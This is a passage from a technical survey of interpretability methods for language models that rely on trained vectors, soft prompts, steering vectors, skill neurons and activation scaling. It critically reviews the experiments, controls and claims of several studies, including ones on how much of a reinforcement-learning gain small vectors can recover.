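| Entity type | 7.64 | 0.70 | 93.81% | 77.90 points |
| Same referent | 7.39 | 0.45 | 90.54% | 12.21 points |
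| Part of speech | 7.21 | 0.27 | 94.28% | 81.70 points |
| Phrase type | 7.17 | 0.23 | 86.66% | 51.00 points |
| Role for the verb | 7.04 | 0.10 | 85.46% | 52.10 points |

Parts of speech had the highest accuracy but only the third-largest effect on loss. Li and colleagues conclude that probing accuracy does not reflect a property's importance to the model. But ranking the properties by accuracy and by effect on loss gives fairly similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.7. Raw accuracy overstates how well the probe does on the shared-reference task, where always guessing the most common label scores 78.33 percent. If we rank the tasks by their accuracy above this kind of baseline, the correlation drops to 0.1, which supports the paper's conclusion better than its own comparison does. With only five properties, neither correlation is strong evidence.

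The damage from removing any 96 heads is a bigger problem. A loss of 3.42 corresponds to a perplexity of about 31, and a loss of 6.94 to more than 1,000. The experiment therefore compares versions of GPT-2 that can hardly predict text, and the differences between them are small compared with the damage they share. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the removed heads may also have had other functions. Removing a few heads at a time would better test what GPT-2 normally uses.

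Later studies of grammar still use diagnostic probes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* relies on control tasks for parts of speech. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains linear classifiers on the activation at a sentence's last token in Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It excludes instruction-tuned models because instruction tuning changes next-token probabilities in ways that would confound the analysis.

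Tuned prompts can also test how stable a model's answers are, which avoids the question of where the knowledge came from. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) puts a trained soft prompt before syllogisms, logic problems such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", to test whether it shifts the model's judgements and whether the shift transfers to other problems. Ordinary phrases in the same place sometimes changed individual answers but did not have the same transferable effect, which is a reason to doubt that the trained prompt works like an unusual written instruction. But a judgement that optimised vectors can change may still be stable under any text a user would write.

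### Reading upcoming words from one hidden state

A hidden state is the activation at one position after one layer. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single hidden state contains information about words beyond the next one. They studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they asked whether the hidden state at "in" already contains enough information to produce "York".

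They tested this by moving the state into a different run of the model:

1. Run GPT-J on the original text and copy the hidden state at the last token after layer $\ell$.
2. Run GPT-J on a soft prompt of ten trained vectors, and replace the hidden state at the last prompt position after layer $\ell$ with the copied one.
3. Add the true next token, "New", and read the model's prediction for the token after it.
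4. Adjust the ten vectors to bring this prediction closer to the one GPT-J makes with the original text.

They trained a separate prompt for each layer on 10,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others. All the examples were places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. With states from layer 14, the model's prediction for the token after next matched its original prediction more than 48 percent of the time.

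The ten vectors have 40,960 numbers, but they are the same for every text, so they cannot contain anything specific to Madison Square Garden. They could help the model guess "York" from "New", since the model also receives "New". But the best possible way to guess from that token alone is a table of the token that most often follows each token. Pal and colleagues built such a table from 900,000 documents, and it scored 20.1 percent. If the table had the same next token to work from, most of the gap between 20 and 48 percent must come from the copied state. Running the trained prompt with a state from an unrelated text would test this directly. For predictions three or four tokens ahead, the model receives two or three true tokens, so a table of pairs is no longer an adequate baseline.

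At layer 14, on examples where the last token of the text had at least four characters, the trained prompts scored 52.1 percent. Handwritten prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" scored 18.0 percent with the same hidden states, and linear classifiers trained on the states scored about 24 percent. Pal and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's own layers can extract information that a linear classifier cannot. This may be true, but the comparison is unfair because the linear classifiers were not given the next token.

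The copied state passes through 14 more layers, which may work out the answer from a summary of the earlier text, so the result does not show that GPT-J had already selected "York" when it processed "in". Accuracy on names that span several tokens was 44 percent, slightly below the overall figure, so the effect isn't limited to fixed expressions.

Pal and colleagues also found that accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, and concluded that these layers encode the information. The method is biased towards this result, because the position of "New" can only use the copied state through attention in later layers, and few of these remain if the copying happens late. A state copied after the final layer cannot affect that position at all, however much information it contains.

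### Training a vector to separate two kinds of text

Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, trained a steering vector to make hidden states easier to classify, with no interest in the model's output. Their task was to tell text written by people from text written by language models. The frozen model, usually Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, only reads the text. They add one vector $v$ of 4,096 numbers at every position in layer 11, average the hidden states over the last eight layers and the last quarter of the text, and scale the average to length 1. If $f_v(x)$ is the result for text $x$, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the typical directions for human and machine text, the probability of class $c$ is

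$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mu_c \cdot f_v(x)}}{e^{\beta\,\mu_0 \cdot f_v(x)} + e^{\beta\,\mu_1 \cdot f_v(x)}},$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed constant. Training adjusts $v$ to make the correct class more probable, while $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ follow the averages of their classes. The method therefore combines a tuned vector with a simple linear classifier.

The detector was trained on 512 pairs of human and ChatGPT texts. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts, it caught 91.9 percent of texts from Google's PaLM and 83.0 percent from Anthropic's Claude Instant, both models from 2023. Without the vector, the scores of human and machine texts overlapped by 18.3 percent for PaLM and 14.1 percent for Claude Instant. Adding the vector separated the scores much more clearly.

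Most of the signal behind this separation was already in the hidden states without the vector. Liang and Li trained ordinary classifiers on hidden states computed without it and tested them on documents that newer models, including GPT-5.4, had revised. When the models had revised every sentence, logistic regression caught 89 percent of the documents and the steered detector caught 92 percent, again with 1 percent false alarms. On text from models not used in training, the figures were 79 and 81 percent. Liang and Li acknowledge that this comparison does not separate the effect of the vector from that of the different classifier.

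On new texts, the vector changed the score of human texts by −1.671 on average and that of machine texts by +0.388, although the same vector was added to both. The later layers must therefore have responded to differences already present in the activations. Training selected a vector that makes these layers amplify those differences, so the separation with the vector overstates how far apart the two kinds of text are without it.

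A failure of this method is hard to interpret. Detection was nearly perfect with Llama 3.1 and with OPT-2.7B, a smaller and older model. With Mistral-7B, a machine text scored higher than a human one only 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Liang and Li attribute such differences to how strongly a model's hidden states mix the two kinds of text. But they used the same training settings for all models, and those settings may not have suited Mistral. Training ordinary classifiers on Mistral's unsteered states would help distinguish these explanations.

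Good separation also does not show that Llama represents who wrote a text. The vector raised the probability of words such as "subsequently", "aforementioned" and "plethora" more on machine-written texts than on human-written ones, so the detector may be responding largely to a formal style.

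## Finding the neurons, layers and token positions a task depends on

Li and colleagues switched off a third of GPT-2's attention heads with their prefixes, which locates a computation only coarsely. Tuning can also point to much smaller parts of a model. One method tunes soft prompts and then looks for single neurons whose activations follow the label. Another trains a multiplier for every layer and token position and checks which multipliers changed during training.

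### Scoring a neuron by how well it predicts the label

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, found that after prompt tuning, the activations of some single neurons in RoBERTa distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones about as well as the whole model did. They call these skill neurons. To find them, they tuned a prompt of 127 vectors for each task and recorded the activations of all 36,864 MLP neurons at every prompt position. Recording at the prompt positions works in RoBERTa because those positions can attend to the input text.

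Let $a_i(N,x)$ be the activation of neuron $N$ at prompt position $i$ for text $x$, and $\bar a_i(N)$ its average over the training texts. An activation above the average counts as predicting label 1, and any other as predicting label 0. The neuron's accuracy on a separate set of texts $D$ is then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_i(N) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\,\mathbb{1}\big[a_i(N,x) > \bar a_i(N)\big] = y\,\Big].$$

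A neuron that is right 8 percent of the time is as informative as one that is right 92 percent of the time, because we can reverse its predictions. The final score allows for this and averages over five prompts $P_1,\dots,P_5$, each tuned from different random numbers:

$$\mathrm{Pred}(N) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\,\max_{i\in P_k}\,\max\big(\mathrm{Acc}_i(N),\;1-\mathrm{Acc}_i(N)\big).$$

The formula picks the best position separately for each prompt because position 12 may have a different function in different prompts. Averaging over five prompts lowers the score of a neuron that happened to match the labels under only one of them.

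Wang and colleagues split each three-label task into two yes-or-no questions, took the best neuron for each question, and trained a small classifier on the two activations. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three columns are controls without tuning, and the random network received random prompts.

| Task | Tuned model | Best neurons, tuned prompt | Random prompt | Handwritten prompt | Random network |
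|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 52.8 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 58.0 |
| Sentiment of tweets (3 labels) | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (3 labels) | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 32.2 |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 54.3 |

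Luck does not explain the high scores. There are about 4.7 million combinations of neuron and position, but with the 13,470 examples used to score review sentences, the best combination would reach only about 52 percent by chance. Averaging a neuron's activation over the words of the text, or taking its maximum, found hardly any highly predictive neurons, so the prompt positions were important for the result.

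Wang and colleagues also argue that skill neurons do not simply respond to certain words. They listed the words whose embeddings were most and least similar to the input weights of the top neuron for review sentences, and judged that these words carry no sentiment. But the ten least similar words include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", which a critic might well use about a bad film. In a more convincing test, they trained RoBERTa to answer with random words instead of "Positive" and "Negative". The ranking of neurons stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, so the neurons don't depend on a particular answer word.

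As with a diagnostic probe, high accuracy does not show that RoBERTa uses the neuron, since a neuron that only reflects an answer the model has already computed would score just as well.

### Damaging the neurons, and keeping only them

To test whether the model depends on its skill neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the neurons' activations, starting with the most predictive neurons. Accuracy fell much more than when they disturbed neurons in random order. Accuracy on the tweet task also fell sharply when they used the neuron rankings from the two film-review tasks. It fell less with rankings from unrelated tasks, so the skill neurons do not simply affect everything the model does.

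In the reverse experiment, they kept the 2 percent of neurons in the top nine layers that ranked highest for the task and fixed the others in those layers at their average activations. Prompt tuning on this reduced model reached 89.3 percent accuracy at classifying the sentiment of review sentences and 70.0 percent at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 91.8 and 76.8 percent on the full model. About 550 neurons in these layers are therefore nearly enough for sentiment, although the attention heads and the three lowest layers remained intact. But without the same test on a random 2 percent, we cannot tell how much the choice of neurons contributed.

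The result of the noise test depends on how one measures a neuron's link to the label. An earlier study of neural networks found that neurons that respond selectively to one class are no more important than others. Wang and colleagues found the same in RoBERTa when they ranked neurons by that study's "selectivity index", but the neurons ranked highest by their own score mattered more.

### Whether the neurons predate the tuning

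RoBERTa's weights were frozen, so prompt tuning cannot have created new neurons. But it changes the input to each neuron, so it may have created the match between a neuron's activation and the label.

The control results in the table differ by task. On review sentences, the best neuron scored 78.1 percent with a random prompt and 52.8 percent in a random network, which means much of the match was present before any tuning. On whether one sentence follows from another, a random prompt gave 39.8 percent, barely above the 33.3 percent for guessing, and tuning raised this to 74.7 percent, so the match appeared almost entirely with the tuned prompt. On tweets, random prompts did no better in the trained network than in the random one.

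Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons most likely arise in the original training. Their evidence comes from two other tuning methods, adapters, which are small trained layers inserted into the network, and BitFit, which trains only the constants that each layer adds. In models tuned these ways, adding noise to the neurons found with soft prompts again hurt performance more than adding noise to random ones. This is good evidence that the neurons matter for more than one way of doing the task, but it doesn't show that they distinguished the labels before any tuning.

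### Neurons that predict better than the model

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, again found skill neurons in RoBERTa and also found them in T5's encoder. T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so the same noise would disturb T5 less. They therefore set T5's skill neurons to zero instead of adding noise, and accuracy again fell much more than it did after zeroing random neurons.

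They then tested the tuned prompts on adversarial texts, which contain typos, synonyms or distracting additions meant to mislead a model. RoBERTa's accuracy at judging whether a passage answers a question dropped from 90.4 to 45.1 percent, and T5's dropped from 92.4 to 60.1 percent.

On the adversarial datasets, the most predictive neurons were more accurate than the models. Part of the gap comes from the scoring formula, because a neuron's score cannot fall below 50 percent and RoBERTa's accuracy did. But the neurons also did better when Ackermann and Ohmer did not reverse any predictions. Luck may explain some of the gap, since the datasets are small and each neuron's score comes from the best of 100 positions. If the formula and luck don't explain all of it, a neuron can follow the right answer while the model gives the wrong one, presumably because the model does not rely on that neuron.

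In T5, mostly the same neurons were predictive on ordinary and adversarial texts, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.84. In RoBERTa, the correlations were close to zero. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may be more robust if it keeps using the same skill neurons. This is plausible, but they compared only two models, and the adversarial texts were designed to fool relatives of RoBERTa. T5's correlations are also higher because many of its neurons are rarely active.

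Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, extended the method to Qwen 1.5, a left-to-right model with 1.8 billion weights. They put the 20 trained vectors after the question so that the vectors' positions could attend to it. They looked for neurons whose activations correlated with any chosen quantity, such as the model's loss on each example, instead of with a label.

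In multiple-choice arithmetic, this search led to a neuron whose ten lowest activations were all on multiplication problems where the last digit is enough to identify the answer. For example, 56510 × 52373 must end in 0, as 2959598230 does. Qwen's activations evidently distinguish problems where this shortcut is available. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether Qwen uses the shortcut, which would require changing the neuron's activation.

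Searching by activation takes little compute, whereas Wang and colleagues judged that disturbing every neuron separately would take too much. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) looks for skill neurons by estimating how changes in each neuron affect the output. This comes closer to testing whether the model uses a neuron, although the estimated effect varies from prompt to prompt.

### One multiplier for each layer and position

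Stoehr and colleagues locate a computation by training the intervention itself. Their method, activation scaling, gives each layer $\ell$ and token position $i$ a single number $\alpha_{\ell,i}$ and changes the activation there to

$$\tilde h_{\ell,i} = (1+\beta\,\alpha_{\ell,i})\,h_{\ell,i}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, setting $\beta = 1$ multiplies the activation by 1.5, and $\beta = -1$ halves it. Setting $\beta = 0$ restores the original model.

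One of their tasks sets a false statement against a stored fact: "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". The multipliers should make the model answer Berlin when $\beta = 1$ and Paris when $\beta = -1$. Let $d_+$ and $d_-$ be the lead of the correct token over the wrong one in these two runs, measured in the scores before softmax. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the resulting next-token probabilities, and $p$ the original ones. For a single prompt, training maximises

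$$-\big[\max(0,\,m-d_+)+\max(0,\,m+d_-)\big]\;-\;\lambda_F\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_+\Vert p)+\mathrm{KL}(p_-\Vert p)\big]\;-\;\lambda_M\sum_{\ell,i}|\alpha_{\ell,i}|.$$

The three parts correspond to the goals of flipping the answer, disturbing little else, and changing few places. In the part about flipping, $m$ is the margin by which each answer should win. If $m = 0$ and Berlin leads by 3 in the first run and by 1 in the second, the first run adds no penalty and the second adds 1. KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. This comparison includes the two answer tokens, so the second goal partly conflicts with flipping the answer. The last sum penalises every multiplier that differs from zero, and $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_M$ set how much the second and third goals count.

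GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, so a prompt of 19 tokens has 19 × 48 = 912 multipliers. Adding a separate vector at each of these places would take 1,600 numbers per place, or 1,459,200 in total. The multipliers are also easier to read, because they form a grid with one number for each layer and token. In a prompt about two people, Tom and Anne, training strengthened the activations at the correct name, Tom, around layers 15 to 20 and weakened those at Anne. The range of layers is more informative than the two names, which we would expect to matter.

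From a search over many training settings, Stoehr and colleagues conclude that multipliers flip answers about as effectively as added vectors. But in a separate comparison on the capitals task in the smallest GPT-2, the vectors did clearly better. On a scale where 0 means that every answer flips both ways, the vectors scored −0.12 on new prompts and the multipliers scored −1.57. When the question was phrased differently, the vectors scored −2.16 and the multipliers −2.66, so neither method generalized well to the new phrasing.

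They also trained the added vectors five times on the same prompt, and the vectors pointed in different directions each time. The change in the length of the activations varied less, and it was concentrated at token positions similar to those the multipliers had picked out. Variation in direction is to be expected, since one prompt does little to constrain 1,600 numbers at each place and steering vectors have been proved not to be unique. These results are a reason to trust the places where the change was concentrated more than the directions of the vectors. However, all five runs used the same prompt and objective, so they could share a bias.

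Agreement with a method that involves no training is therefore better evidence. One such method is activation patching, which copies in activations from another run, as interchange interventions do. In the smallest GPT-2, it highlighted some of the same words as activation scaling, including the false capital. Stoehr and colleagues also used the effects measured by patching as multipliers, which could even flip the model's answer.

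### Whether the located part does the task

Even when some neurons predict an outcome and changing them affects it, the same may be true of other neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this on neurons that supposedly cause false answers. They trained a classifier on the activity of all 348,160 MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B, with a penalty that reduces most of the classifier's weights to zero. On trivia questions, the classifier kept nine neurons and, using only those, scored a false answer as more likely to be false than a correct one 81 percent of the time.

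Switching these nine neurons off lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, a statistically significant drop. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent, so only one point of the drop was specific to the nine. In a medical version of the model, switching off random neurons shifted accuracy by 1.8 points, while switching off the selected ones shifted it by only 0.9. If the selected neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy.

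The selection was not unique either. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that shared, on average, 45 to 69 percent of their combined members. With this kind of penalty, the choice among correlated candidates is known to be more or less arbitrary. Activation scaling uses the same penalty to limit the number of changes, so a multiplier near zero doesn't show that the task doesn't depend on that location.

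A stricter test checks both the chosen neurons and everything left over. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, apply it to subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The parents" should continue with "are" and not "is". Let $m(M)$ be the average lead of the correct verb form in the full model. Let $m(C)$ be the lead when only the chosen neurons $C$ work normally and all others stay at their averages, $m(\bar C)$ the lead in the opposite case, and $m(\varnothing)$ the lead when all neurons stay at their averages. The two measures are

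$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect set has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. If other neurons could substitute for the chosen ones, the model could still produce the right verb without the chosen neurons, and completeness would stay well above 0. A set of about 200 neurons came close to both perfect values. Arora and colleagues chose these neurons by their estimated effect on the output, without a tuned prompt, so the result concerns the model's ordinary processing. But their sentences follow simple templates, and most tasks are less uniform.

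The noise and pruning tests for skill neurons resemble the completeness and faithfulness tests, respectively, but they are less exact and involve a tuned prompt. Their results make it likely that skill neurons contribute to the tuned model's answers. They do not show that the same neurons contribute without the prompt.

If scaling an activation changes the model's answer, the answer is sensitive to the activation at that place. Stoehr and colleagues say this is not enough to locate a behaviour, since changes elsewhere may work equally well. They interpret scaling as strengthening or weakening something the model already encodes. But in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trains a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, one at each of four lengths. Lengthening a vector can thus change what it does as well as how strongly it does it.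 Hewitt's vector was trained to behave this way, however, and a model's own activations may be more regular.

### How often a neuron has one main job

For several years, many researchers thought that neurons usually had more than one function, because some responded to apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If neurons usually have several functions, it is harder to believe that a particular neuron handles sentiment.

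In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues against this view. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

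Studies from November 2026 support parts of it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or dominant role, though some have unrelated roles. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. A neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that concepts share space mainly in the residual stream, which would explain why neurons can be easier to interpret than directions in the stream.

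Even a neuron with a single function may share that function with other neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them related to the fact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons must stay active for each token to keep the rise in loss below 2.9 percent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

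These findings make it more plausible that a skill neuron has a role we can describe, but they come mostly from ordinary text. Wang and colleagues scored neurons at positions filled with trained vectors, and found few highly predictive neurons at the positions of actual words. A neuron whose activation predicts sentiment under a tuned prompt may therefore have a different main function when the model processes a review without one.

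## Studying what fine-tuning changed

Full fine-tuning can change billions of weights, and a list of the changes would not tell us what the model has learned. Researchers can instead look for a much smaller change with the same effect. They freeze the model as it was before fine-tuning, train a few vectors on the same task, and measure how much of the improvement from fine-tuning the vectors reproduce. If the vectors reproduce most of it, researchers analyse them, because they are far easier to study than the weight changes.

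### Matching reinforcement learning with one vector per layer

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, applied this method to reinforcement learning on mathematics. In this kind of training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the update makes correct solutions more probable. Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if solution $y$ to problem $x$ is correct and 0 if not, and let $b(x)$ be the average over all the solutions to that problem. The trained numbers $\varphi$ then move in the direction

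$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\varphi \log p_\theta(y\mid x;\,\varphi)\Big].$$

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, $b$ is 0.25, so each correct solution has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. If none is correct, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on training. The model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves sometimes.

The researchers trained one vector for each layer and added it at every token position. For Llama 3.1 8B, this comes to 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. The table compares the vectors with full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder ones. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

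| Model | GSM8K: untrained | Vectors | Full fine-tuning | MATH: untrained | Vectors | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The vectors recovered most of the gain in every case, and on MATH they beat full fine-tuning of the smallest model by 7 points. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training so few numbers limits overfitting. But they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full fine-tuning might have done better with others.

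They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills the model already has and does not create fundamentally new ones. Their argument rests on an openly stated working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features already in the network. That assumption is too strong, since a trained vector has made a model imitate a random neural network. A better argument is that the reward only indicates whether a final answer is right, so the vectors learn only from solutions the model wrote itself. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91 percent on GSM8K by training 13 numbers that modify its weights. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, hardly enough to store a method for solving word problems. Training on worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as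 well.

### A last-layer vector that mostly adds one word

When every layer has its own vector, it is hard to tell which vector is responsible for the gain. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a single vector at one layer, and repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

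| | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, Qwen scored 42.9 using vectors at every layer and 40.1 using the best single vector. Greedy decoding raised the untrained Qwen's score by 10.5 points, over a third of what full fine-tuning added with sampling. Greedy decoding made much less difference after fine-tuning, so part of the gain from fine-tuning probably comes from making the model's choices less random.

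The last-layer vector closed 51 percent of the gap between the untrained and the fully fine-tuned Qwen. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more probable and others less so. To find out which, the researchers compared its direction with the one the final matrix assigns to each token. The closest match was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

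They then measured how the vector changed the model's probabilities on 1,000 problems. "To" gained the most, mainly as the first word of the answer. The model adds the vector at every position, but the effect is visible only where the word is already plausible. If the vector raises a token's score by 3, a probability of 20 percent becomes 83 percent, while a probability of 0.001 percent becomes only 0.02 percent.

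These measurements did not show whether starting with "To" improved the answers or was a side effect. The researchers removed the vector, put "To" at the end of each prompt, and let the untrained model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding, about 75 percent of the vector's gain.

This substitution test could have contradicted the interpretation. If "To" had been a side effect, adding it to the prompt should have changed little. The 2025 study had no such test. It listed the tokens closest to the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found programming terms at layer 2, words about correctness at layer 17, and "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. It attributed the programming terms to the similarity between code and mathematical notation, which may be right, but the analysis could not have contradicted that explanation.

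The substitution test also measures how much of the vector's gain the explanation leaves out, here about a quarter. It does not show why "To" helps. Perhaps answers that begin "To solve this problem" tend to go through the steps. Trying other common opening words would show whether "To" itself matters.

Other interpretations of this kind have done less well when tested. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) recovered 73 to 90 percent of full fine-tuning performance in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with a very small change to the weights. The parts of this change seemed to correspond to recognisable reasoning signals, but steering the model with them gave inconclusive results.

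### Vectors in earlier layers

A vector added at the second-to-last layer of Qwen passes through the attention and MLP of the last layer. To find out which of the two it acts through, Sinii and colleagues added it at later points. When they added it after the MLP, it did only about as well as the last-layer vector. It kept more than half of its gain when they added it between attention and the MLP, so a large part of the effect depends on how the MLP processes it.

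The rest of the gain came through the values of a single attention head. Write $s'$ for what the head's value matrix makes of the added vector. The attention weights $a_j$ sum to 1, so

$$\sum_j a_j\,(v_j + s') = \sum_j a_j v_j + s'.$$

The head therefore adds $s'$ to its output regardless of what it attends to. Adding the vector only to any one head's queries or keys, which could have changed what the head attends to, had little effect. A vector trained directly between attention and the MLP scored 38.8, at least as good as the original. It too made "To" more probable at the start. Elsewhere it favoured "calculations" over "solution" and made line breaks and Python comment markers, which often come before mathematics, more likely.

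The explanation for the last layer does not apply to the whole network. The average shift that the last-layer vector produced in the final hidden state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the shifts from vectors at other layers, while those other shifts had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another.

Vectors at two of Qwen's later layers scored only about 21, far below those at neighbouring layers. A rescaling step at the start of a later layer caused the drop, and a vector placed just after this step did about as well as those at neighbouring layers. A poor score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has nothing to do with reasoning.

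The Llama results were weaker. When sampling, the last-layer vector closed only 20 percent of the gap, and with greedy decoding it made almost no difference. It matched no token well (the top similarity was 0.12), though the closest tokens included "final" and "Step". Putting "Step" at the end of the prompt still helped. With greedy decoding it helped more than the vector did, probably because the vector disturbs every later token, whereas the added word appears only once. The researchers also found no single head that carried the missing part of the second-to-last vector's effect, so the simple mechanism in Qwen may be specific to that model.

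### Moving the vectors to related models

Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors at every layer of one model and added them to related models of the same size. They scored the results on a scale where 0 means no gain and 1 means the same gain as the receiving model's own vectors. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.74 in Qwen2.5-7B but −0.34 in its instruction-tuned version, where they reduced performance. Most other combinations gave some gain, and they conclude that the useful directions largely survive further training.

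The Llama result depends on the prompt format. When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the base model's format, vectors from the base model scored 0.74 and raised accuracy from 3.3 to 17.0 percent. In the format from their main experiments, the untrained Instruct model scored 11.8 percent, and adding the same vectors left it at 11.7 percent. The vectors may therefore have mainly corrected for an unsuitable format.

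### Soft prompts that imitate a fine-tuned model

Equal accuracy does not show that the vectors and full fine-tuning change a model in the same way. Distillation allows a closer comparison because it trains the vectors to imitate the outputs of the fine-tuned model, called the teacher.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained soft prompts of 256 vectors on correct solutions from teacher models trained with reinforcement learning. With these prompts, the frozen models recovered at least 90 percent of the teacher's gain in 22 of 23 settings in mathematics, programming and multi-step computer tasks. For the 20-billion-weight version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the prompt raised accuracy in mathematics from 76.5 to 89.7 percent, compared with 90.2 percent for the teacher. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers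 chose the best version of each prompt by its score on the test problems. In one run, recovery peaked at 92.6 percent but ended at 85.7 percent.

A short prompt can recover much of the gain. In GPT-OSS, two vectors recovered 51 percent of it and 32 recovered 90 percent. A 256-vector prompt still recovered 90.5 percent when only 69 percent of the solutions it was trained on were correct. The prompt therefore seems to learn mostly the teacher's way of working, which incorrect solutions also show.

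To study this GPT-OSS prompt, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the same written solutions and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. If $T$ is the teacher, $S$ the frozen model and $S{+}P$ the frozen model with the prompt, the share of the gap that the prompt closes is

$$G = 1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(T\,\Vert\,S{+}P)}{\mathrm{KL}(T\,\Vert\,S)}.$$

The prompt reduced the average difference from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8 percent of the gap. It made "But", "Check" and question marks more probable, and "So" and "Thus" less probable. The researchers conclude that the prompt mainly makes the model check its intermediate results, as the teacher does.

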